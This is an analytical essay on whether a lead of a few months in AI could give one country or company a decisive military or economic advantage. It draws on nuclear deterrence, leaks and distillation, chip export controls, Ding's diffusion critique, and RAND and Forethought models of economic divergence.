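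A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself, and Fearon suggested that a country worried about missile defences could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

#### Cutting the order to launch

Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems are the hardest part of the problem to judge, and the part where a short lead is most likely to matter. Winter-Levy called such attacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence. The American system has more than 150 components, some vulnerable, and a successful intrusion could delay a response while the attacker hunted down submarines and mobile missile launchers.

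Delaying retaliation is not the same as preventing it. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country no longer exists. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead. The attacker would also need to stay inside the network undetected for some time, because the intrusion, if discovered, might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

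Speed could also help an attacker strike before the enemy's leaders can respond. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the enemy's coast can reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a response. Cyberattacks could lengthen that response time. The attacker would still have to deal with any enemy submarines at sea, whose commanders would not need to respond quickly.

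### How long a lead each argument needs

Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened country adapts, but they don't name a number of months. They accept that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". The Soviet Union faced something similar from about the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking its submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the Navy was never good enough at tracking them to carry out a disarming strike.

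| Argument | What the leader has to do | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, Gulf War comparison | Field weapons 20 to 30 years ahead | 2 to 3 years if military technology advances ten times faster |
| Situational Awareness, rapid explosion | Disable the rival's forces by hacking | Months |
| Pimpale | Build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than the rival can respond | No figure given, but the building implies years |
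| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Find and destroy every weapon before the rival adapts | Depends on how fast the rival adapts |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Outgrow the rival until its deterrent fails | Probably unattainable against China, long against countries without their own AI |
| Fearon | Overcome a well-protected nuclear arsenal | No lead is likely to be enough |

Many countermeasures are cheap and simple, so a rival that is months behind in AI can still make decoy trucks or send more submarines to sea. The lead in AI may therefore matter less than how soon the rival notices the danger. Suppose the leader needs six months to find the rival's weapons and prepare a strike, and the rival needs two months to hide them again. If the rival notices within four months, it can hide its weapons before the leader is ready to strike, but if it notices after five, the leader has a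 month in which to attack.

The most dangerous breakthroughs would be those a rival can't detect. A rival can see satellite launches and factory construction, but it can't easily see that an AI has started to interpret pictures and signals the leader collected years ago. Winter-Levy thought this kind of progress could open larger windows of opportunity. It also requires less construction than any other route to a disarming strike, so it offers the best case for a lead of months being decisive against a nuclear power. Even then, the leader's armed forces would have to trust the results and plan a simultaneous attack on everything the AI had found.

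The lead required also depends on how much danger a leader would accept, which nuclear policy specialists have long debated, according to Winter-Levy. The most common view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons is no victory, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed damage limitation instead, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order one.

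A government that would risk losing two cities needs a smaller capability gap, and so a shorter lead, than one that would risk none. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also distinguishes China from Russia by their ability to compete in AI. It expects China to use its own AI to keep any attack too uncertain to attempt. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, and might lose its power slowly, as the Soviet Union did, without anyone attacking its arsenal. Such a decline would take a lead of many years.

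## Judging whether the lead would last

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage even in a soft takeoff, by which he meant progress like that of the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance of this at 30% or more if takeoff was soft.

He thought that if all of Germany as it was in 1939 had travelled back to 1910, it would have been a strong favourite in a war against the rest of the world combined. He also thought that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He divided those 30 years by the speed-up to get his range of 0.3 to 3 years.

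In Kokotajlo's model, the leading companies stop publishing at some point but keep using whatever others publish. The company with the most private discoveries then has more ideas to work with than any rival, even if everyone else combined discovers more.

If research speeds up 10 to 100 times, the leader's advantage grows only if secrets don't start leaking that much faster too. Suppose rivals learn each of the leader's secrets after six months. At the old pace of research, the leader is never more than six months of progress ahead. If research runs ten times faster and leaks still take six months, the leader can be ahead by what used to be five years of progress. If leaks also come ten times faster, the lead is again at most six months of progress at the old pace.

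Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up only a little, because spying depends on people who have to work their way up inside an organisation. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company would have to guard one organisation for a few years at most. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

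### The objections to hoarding

Paul Christiano objected that a company that hoards its technology should fall behind, especially in computing power, because competitors that sell theirs can spend the income on developing more. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies will fund a loss-making project for years, as Google's parent company was then doing with DeepMind. But if AI is making the whole economy boom, a backer who started out rich will soon be poor compared with the companies that sold their technology. Kokotajlo came to accept that this would shrink a private project's lead, though a government could still fund a project by taxing the growing economy.

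Another reader suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading American AI companies now do this, which solves much of the money problem but also lets rivals study the product.

Christiano also thought that AI progress depended more on computing power, energy and data than on a few brilliant people talking to each other. In his view, a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would account for a large share of the world's spending, and would be more like an alliance of states than a company. He agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, so the main disagreement was about companies. One reader objected that a project's spending of a billion dollars a year would be only about a hundred-thousandth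 of the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a smaller share of the region's income than that and ruled it three years later.

The projects behind the leader might also pool their research. Kokotajlo thought a large alliance would struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader, since some member would always leak or sell them. He expected two or three alliances of nearly equal strength, which would make it hard for anyone to dominate.

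In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reported a mistake that none of his critics had found. He had confused a lead in private ideas with a lead in time. He concluded that if the leader makes only a small part of the world's discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in the past, because leaks would not keep pace with technological progress. So the argument depends on how much the leader discovers by itself and how long it can keep those discoveries from its rivals.

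### Copying ideas and hiring people

RAND's model of economic competition represents diffusion with a single parameter, but in AI it happens in several ways that work at different speeds.

The slowest way to catch up is to work out independently how a rival did something. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some using several times less computing power.

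A follower that understood each new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI estimates would take about three months. If the follower catches up by copying methods, the lead would therefore last at least roughly that long, unless AI also shortens training.

Methods also spread when researchers change companies. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion piece to its scenario *AI 2027*, describes companies luring away each other's best researchers and questioning them about technical secrets. It suggests that such leaks are why all the big companies in the US and China are within about a year of each other.

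Staff movement probably narrows the gaps between American companies more than it helps China. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Ideas also flow towards the leader. Big American labs read academic papers and can study Chinese open-weight models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its model Inkling. As long as the leader keeps its own weights private, open weights mostly help followers catch up with each other.

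### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation is faster. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counts over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

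Distillation could speed up along with AI itself, because a follower can automate nearly all of the work and doesn't have to wait for a human spy to be promoted. This poses a problem for Kokotajlo's condition about leaks.

It is harder to say how much distillation helps. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (fragments of text) between them. One stage of Olmo 3's training used about 20 billion, so this is enough to improve a model noticeably. He thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. But a follower can't just train on all the answers it collects, since researchers have often found that text from a stronger model makes a weaker one worse. Large-scale reinforcement learning also requires a model to learn from its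 own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Lambert concluded that distillation was useful but not crucial, and that its effect would be hard to measure in months.

Epoch AI guessed that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a threefold saving is worth very roughly six months of progress at that pace. If the leader's progress ran ten times faster, that estimate would fall to less than three weeks.

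Two other writers expect Chinese labs to manage without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says it is far from the main driver of their progress. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that the labs would suffer a temporary setback if American companies blocked it, and that independent labs would be hurt most because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

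These predictions had a first test in November 2026, when Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that better defences against distillation were part of the reason, and that new chip rules could push the release into 2027. A delay of a few months fits the rough calculation above, but it is one company's delay and has at least two causes. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week.

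### Stealing the model itself

A follower that steals the leader's weights gets the finished model without training it. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated them already. His account is second-hand and doesn't establish that anyone has taken weights.

Theft would shrink the lead to the age of the stolen model, but the lead could grow again. Suppose the follower steals the leader's newest model on the day it is finished. Both sides then use it for research, but the leader has more chips, so its research runs at ten times the old pace and the follower's at four times. After three months, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace and the follower has made 12. The follower needs another four and a half months to reach the point the leader has already reached. A single theft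 would therefore help the follower keep up for a few months at most, and it would have to keep stealing to stay level.

Stolen source code and methods might be less useful in a fast takeoff. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 post said that 30 years was plenty of time to learn to use stolen industrial secrets, but a third of a year might be too short to learn to use stolen code as skillfully as the people who wrote it. Someone else replied that automated testing would also speed up the learning. Which of them is right probably depends on how good the follower's own AI already is.

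### What secrecy costs

The leader can stop distillation by keeping its best models to itself or selling them only to customers it trusts, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Rivals then see less of what is possible and have less to copy, though they can still gain from theft and from staff who leave the leader.

A leader that stopped selling access to its models would lose income, which raises Christiano's objection again. Lambert doubted that any leading company would do this, because selling access is the core of its business. But in a very fast takeoff, the leader would have to go without that income for only a few months, which even a company that depends on sales might survive, though it probably couldn't do so through a takeoff lasting several years.

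Security measures for staff can also slow research. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security a great deal, but warns that if a government moves researchers to a military base and takes away their phones, many will quit. A leader that slows its own research by a third to stop leaks shrinks the capability gap it is trying to protect. This may be less of a problem once AI systems do most of the research, because losing human staff would then slow it less.

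### How far chips protect the lead

The strongest arguments that a lead would last are about chips, because a follower can copy the leader's ideas but not its data centres.

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a fivefold difference. But each country's chips are spread among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China gathered two-thirds of its chips into one national project, it would have 10% of the world total. The largest American company might have 15% to 20% by then, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. This is why, in *AI 2027*, China stays only three to six months behind.

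They think China's large number of scientists would not make up the difference. In their model of takeoff, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best people alive, make progress only 25 times faster, because experiments need chips. By that model, having two to four times as many human scientists would hardly matter.

In the same analysis, whether the lead lasts depends on when takeoff happens. The AI Futures Project expects that if the United States enforces its chip controls poorly, a slight lead in 2027 will shrink to almost nothing by 2030 as China learns to make its own chips. With strict enforcement, it expects a strong lead to last until 2035 or beyond. The project concedes that a takeoff in the 2030s would put China in a strong position.

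### Anthropic's goal of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could turn a lead of several months into one of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its account, Chinese labs have plenty of talent but too few chips. They have stayed close by getting around American controls and distilling American models. If governments stopped both, Chinese labs would feel the full effect of having fewer chips. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and this advantage compounds as AI does more of the research.

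According to one forecast cited in its paper, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By another estimate the paper cites, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if controls were tighter.

Anthropic didn't explain how it got from these ratios to 12 to 24 months. If both sides had equally good algorithms and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, an elevenfold difference in chips would give a lead of roughly a year, or just over. The same method gives about ten months for the present sevenfold difference, while Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months from 2023 to 2025. A 12-month lead is therefore plausible if controls work and copying largely stops, but a 24-month lead would also require the leader to have much better algorithms.

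The controls have not moved steadily in that direction, and the United States loosened them in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials began judging applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, under strict conditions, instead of refusing them by default.

In November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to bring remote access to American chips into line with the controls on physical shipments. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in data centres abroad, which the controls on shipments did not prevent.

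Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several data centres that operate as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for many American-owned operations there.

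People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot were the only follower and kept releasing models two months behind, its lag would range from two to eight months and average five with a six-month interval. A 12-month interval would raise the average to eight months and the peak to 14. Other Chinese labs would fill some of the gaps, but they rent chips abroad too.

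Controls of this kind take effect slowly compared with a fast takeoff. Data centres that already served Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence. If a government waited until takeoff had begun to impose such a rule, a three-month lead would be over before the deadline passed.

### Jeffrey Ding's reply

Two weeks after Anthropic's paper, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding published a reply in ChinAI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He noted that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and that the new paper had moved the decisive moment to 2028. Ding argued that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls look much worse, because they encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would be ready by the time it mattered. The AI Futures Project concedes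 something close to this about a takeoff in the 2030s, so much of its disagreement with Ding is about dates.

Ding's deeper objection was to the claim that an army could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which end up in nearly every industry, and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and supply, and much less through spectacular new weapons.

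### Why adoption may matter more than being first

On this view, a country gains power from a technology when its factories, offices and armed forces use it well, and another country may do this better than the inventor. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguishing improvements in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from adoption, which they expect to take decades.

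A lead of a few months in the best model then matters very little. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, conclude that a model close to the best is good enough for most industries if firms use it widely. They think China may be years ahead in such use. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals. In China, 72% of people say they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

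Ding, whose book they cite, believes the opposite about China. He points out that Chinese companies adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong providers such as Alibaba. Robots and cloud computing are both reasonable indicators, but they give opposite results, perhaps because China is better at adopting technology in factories than in offices. So even if adoption decides the contest, it isn't yet clear who is winning.

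A short lead in inventing a technology would outweigh differences in adoption speed only if adoption became very fast. Suppose one country needs 20 years to put a technology to full use and its rival needs 15. The rival's five-year advantage makes a three-month lead for the first country irrelevant. If the rival always takes a quarter less time, the three-month lead outweighs that advantage only when the slower country needs less than a year, which would require adoption more than 20 times faster than in this example.

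A short lead becomes decisive across a whole economy only if two kinds of bottleneck are overcome. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes those that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. With both in place, takeoff lasts decades.

| | AI research stays gradual | AI research speeds up sharply |
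|---|---|---|
| **Adoption takes decades** | The better adopter gains most, whoever was first | The leader has far better AI but little time to use it before the follower catches up |
| **Adoption takes months** | Both sides put similar AI to use, a few months apart | A lead of months could become a large and lasting lead in power |

The top right case has an exception for uses of AI that need hardly any adoption. For example, a government that already has skilled hackers could use a better hacking model almost at once. The diffusion position is therefore strongest on economic power and conventional armies, and weakest on the cyberattacks that the argument for "mere months" relies on.

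Ding considered whether AI that improves itself would also spread faster, and answered with an example from OpenAI. Three engineers there built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad code, and their main job became designing the conditions in which the AI could work. An entire army or economy would need far more reorganisation than this team did.

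One reader replied that Ding had not taken seriously how much AI might improve in a short time. Unlike electricity, sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of redesigning a factory and retraining its workers. That could remove much of the delay caused by a shortage of skilled people. It would do less to reduce delays caused by construction, or by the unwillingness of generals and managers to hand over decisions.

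## A simulation of leads of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months

A short lead lasts if it grows faster than rivals erode it by copying. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, modelled this in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February 2026. He gave one side a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, then simulated the next 20 years thousands of times.

The model is about income, not war. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage by whether the gap between two countries is growing or shrinking, whatever its size. A country only 10% richer than its rival has this advantage if its lead reinforces itself faster than the rival can close the gap, but a country twice as rich doesn't have it if the rival is catching up.

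### Two blocs and four gaps

The leader and the follower are blocs, which can be single countries or alliances. Sytsma tracked four gaps between them:

- technology, meaning how productive each side's AI and other methods make a unit of work
- deployment, meaning how much work each side gets per person from people and AI together
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI
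- capital, meaning factories, machines and other investment.

He measured each gap as a natural logarithm, so 0 means the two sides are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. This lets him add advantages that would otherwise be multiplied. If the leader has 50% better technology and gets twice as much work per person, its income per person will be three times the follower's once its capital has grown to match.

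The gaps reinforce one another. Better technology makes AI easier to deploy, and wider deployment gives developers data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise income, part of which the leader can spend on hardware. If the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, deployment slows, and it learns only from the AI it runs. The follower also imitates and builds, which by itself shrinks the deployment and hardware gaps by roughly 9% to 37% a year.

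The technology gap grows each year by

outside advantage + λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

where β is the strength of learning from deployment, and λ is the rate at which a technology gap feeds itself or, if negative, decays. When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap.

A lead can still grow when λ is negative. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology and deployment gaps each decay at 20% a year. The lead grows as long as each gap adds slightly more than 20% of its own size to the other every year. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, a slower loop can take over, in which income pays for hardware, and hardware allows more deployment and learning.

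Sytsma ran the model with two speeds of investment. With fast capital, firms expand as soon as better technology makes it worthwhile, and the leader in the example above immediately has three times the follower's income. With slow capital, the leader starts at about 2.2 times and approaches three times over many years. Slow investment delays divergence but doesn't prevent technology and deployment from reinforcing each other.

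### The rate at which a technology gap feeds itself

The most important number is λ, the yearly growth rate of the logarithm of the technology gap. Sytsma let it range from −0.30 to 0.50. At −0.30, copying halves the logarithm every 2.3 years. At 0.50, the logarithm doubles every 1.4 years, even without any contribution from deployment.

The lower end comes from economists' estimates that research loses about 15% of its value a year, with room for copying to go twice as fast. The upper end has no historical precedent, so Sytsma worked it out from Eth and Davidson's estimates of automated research:

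1. Software efficiency doubles every six months, which is a growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 a year.
2. Automation makes software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma used four, so a leader with automated research gains an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year.
3. He assumed that half of software progress counts towards technology as the model defines it, which leaves 2.1.
4. He assumed that a quarter of this remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can, which leaves about 0.53. He rounded this down to 0.5.

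The assumption that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying is a guess, and the answer is proportional to that fraction. If only 5% survived, the upper end would be about 0.1.

This calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. A follower three months behind would presumably automate three months later, and most of the difference in pace would then disappear. Each simulation still keeps the same λ for all 20 years.

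The units also don't match. The 0.53 is a difference in growth rates, which means the leader's technology pulls ahead by about 70% a year, however large the gap already is. But λ multiplies the existing gap. In the first year, a λ of 0.5 adds only about 8% if the leader's technology is 13% better, much less than the calculation implies, but widens the gap about twentyfold if it is 100 times better, which is much more.

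### The results

Sytsma drew each uncertain parameter independently from a range in which every value was equally likely. He ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of head start and speed of capital.

During the head start, an outside advantage adds between 0 and 1 a year to the leader's gap in each of technology, deployment and hardware. An advantage of 0.5 makes the leader's technology about 65% better after one year, and an advantage of 1 makes it about seven times better after two years. The outside advantage fades gradually after the head start ends.

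He then counted the runs in which the leader became 100 times richer than the follower by year 20. If the two start out equal, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. With 10% of its income, a leader that rich could spend ten times the follower's entire income on AI hardware.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
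|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

With fast capital, lengthening the lead from 3 to 24 months raises the share of extreme outcomes from 45.8% to 62.0%, a difference too large to be chance. The difference between 6 and 12 months might be chance, because with 500 runs, each percentage could easily be off by four points in either direction. Fast capital seems to have about the same effect as a longer lead, since 12 months with fast capital gives nearly the same result as 24 months with slow capital.

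In the middle category's runs, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's, a much smaller advantage than the word "decisive" suggests.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ. These took about ten years on average, though Sytsma reports in the summary that some took as little as three. The other 82 reached the gap through accumulation alone, typically in about 14.5 years. In 80 of these, the loop ran through income and hardware. The development flywheel produced the gap alone in only two, because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware.

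### Why the feedback matters more than the months

About a fifth of runs converge, whatever the length of the head start. The equations are linear apart from the hardware limit, so a longer head start makes the gap larger but doesn't change whether it shrinks or grows afterwards.

The technology equation alone shows what the months do. Suppose deployment adds nothing, capital is fast, and the leader has an outside advantage of 0.5 a year that stops when the head start ends. After 20 years, the leader's income is this many times the follower's:

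| λ | 3-month head start | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6 | 34 | 810 |

If the gap decays, even a two-year lead leaves the leader only 7% richer. If λ is 0.1, a three-month lead gives a modest advantage and a two-year lead gives an overwhelming one. If λ is 0.2, a three-month lead is enough to produce a 780-fold gap. The length of the lead therefore matters most when the feedback is positive but weak, because no lead is decisive when the feedback is negative and almost any lead is decisive when it is strong.

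At a λ of 0.2, a two-year head start would make the leader richer by a 20-digit factor, which no real economy could achieve. The model has no ceiling on technology. Sytsma acknowledges that if the follower caught up faster as the gap widened, some of this runaway growth would level off at a large but finite gap.

### When the follower responds late

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still avoid a 100-fold gap if it did nothing until the leader was five times richer. He tried two kinds of policy. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on market access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, so that the leader learns less from deployment.

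| Follower's policy | Runs saved from a 100-fold gap if the technology gap feeds itself | Runs saved if it decays |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When the gap was self-reinforcing, strong denial that failed to prevent the extreme outcome delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but even strong denial that began when the gap was small prevented only about a quarter of these outcomes. Sytsma concluded that weaker action taken early tends to work better than stronger action taken late.

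Denial does poorly in large part because he modeled weak policies. Even the strongest lowers λ by only 0.06, while the positive values he drew go up to 0.50, so it could make a self-feeding gap decay in only about one draw in eight. A policy that halved λ might do far better. The results also assume that the follower can restrict the leader's hardware, which requires control over something the leader needs and can't easily replace.

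### What the percentages depend on

Sytsma chose wide parameter ranges to explore many possible futures, and he doesn't present them as forecasts. The range for λ, for example, runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so when every value is equally likely, 62.5% of draws are positive. The 45.8% result is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a three-month lead ends in economic dominance.

The result depends heavily on the range chosen for λ. About 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λ. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that λ is positive, meaning that the technology gap would feed itself, should therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20%, not 51%, the average over all 4,000 runs. This estimate still uses all of Sytsma's other ranges, including those for learning from deployment,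 for which he had no evidence.

The fastest copying in the simulation may also be too slow for AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model in which diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining capability gap every month, a rate of about 1.3 a year. That is more than four times the fastest rate in the RAND study. Gan chose it to fit an assumed six-month lag and a follower that would need a year to catch a leader that stopped, so it isn't a measurement either.

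The rate of copying would make a large difference. Suppose the deployment gap decays at a mid-range 22.5% a year and hardware is plentiful. The gap would then shrink in about 25% of random combinations of the two deployment feedbacks at Sytsma's fastest rate of copying, and in about 65% at Gan's rate.

A software intelligence explosion also doesn't guarantee a positive λ, because technological progress can amplify itself without the gap between two countries doing the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes a model of several research groups whose shared improvements make progress self-amplifying for the whole field, even though no group could achieve this alone. In that case the follower would accelerate along with the leader. Progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying, so the large research speed-up behind Sytsma's upper limit doesn't by itself show that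 the feedback is strong.

A three-month head start in the simulation is a period in which the leader gains in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model, which is different from a three-month calendar lead. At a typical outside advantage of 0.5 a year, the head start makes the leader's technology about 13% better. By Sytsma's own figures for software, a three-month calendar lead at the old pace of research would amount to about 19%, so the two are roughly similar before takeoff. If the leader's research ran ten times faster, however, the same calendar lead would put it almost sixfold ahead, while the head start would still add 13% before any feedback.

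The simulation also assumes that AI works reliably, does what its owners want and can do any job a person can. Sytsma found that relaxing the last assumption could widen or narrow the gap that comes from deploying AI, depending on how much AI each side already uses, but wouldn't rule out a decisive advantage. He left out trade in goods, third countries and alliances. He also didn't claim that a richer country could force a poorer one to obey, so a 100-fold income gap is weak evidence of who would win a war.

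### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson made a similar argument about economic dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), but started from the size of whole economies. When countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. Davidson expects that once AI can do mental and physical work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up. A country further along this path would then grow faster than those behind it.

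In one of his examples, one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, so the larger is 14 years ahead. If both later reach a point where output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times larger and has more than 99% of their combined output.

A lead of months needs much faster growth to achieve the same ratio.

| Lead | Time in which the economy must double for a 128-fold gap |
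|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 days |
| 6 months | 26 days |
| 12 months | 7 weeks |
| 24 months | 3.4 months |

Davidson expects robots and factories to double once a year at first, and thinks it plausible that an economy near the limits of technology could double in weeks. Until robots and factories double much faster than once a year, a country's existing size matters far more than a few months of lead in AI.

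Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leader to outgrow them. If the United States has 25% of world output and the other countries trade freely with one another, their combined economy is larger and grows faster. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The RAND model has no such threshold, and even the smallest lead compounds in it if the feedback is strong enough.

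A lead in AI might take a country past the threshold. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise from 25% to about 73%. The same relative growth would raise China's share to about two-thirds. The United States and its main allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

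Of the objections, Davidson takes copying most seriously. AI can supply plenty of thinking, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn more by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that enrich its own companies. Davidson thinks a country probably could outgrow the world if it made that effort, but he doubts that the United States in its present form would make it. He thinks an American-led alliance is more likely to extend its chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian states.

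Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He extended his argument about slow leaks to physical products, which he expected would be obsolete by the time engineers elsewhere copied them. He thought a six-month lead in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027* could let China, and perhaps even Israel, outgrow everyone else. He then withdrew one version of the claim about Israel, because an America with more than ten times Israel's computing power would catch up quickly.

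Davidson granted that a six-month lead would be a huge advantage at that speed, worth about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Copying might then be too slow. But the follower would get equally good AI once software progress levelled off, and could catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead. He thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader can acquire more than half of the world's useful factories and machines within about six months of software progress levelling off. Kokotajlo expected the industrial boom to overlap with the software explosion, which would make this easier.

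Davidson also pointed out that a short lead weakens the leader's bargaining position. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could demand a large share of the profits for its help. If the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around ASML by buying it, hiring away its staff or stealing its data.

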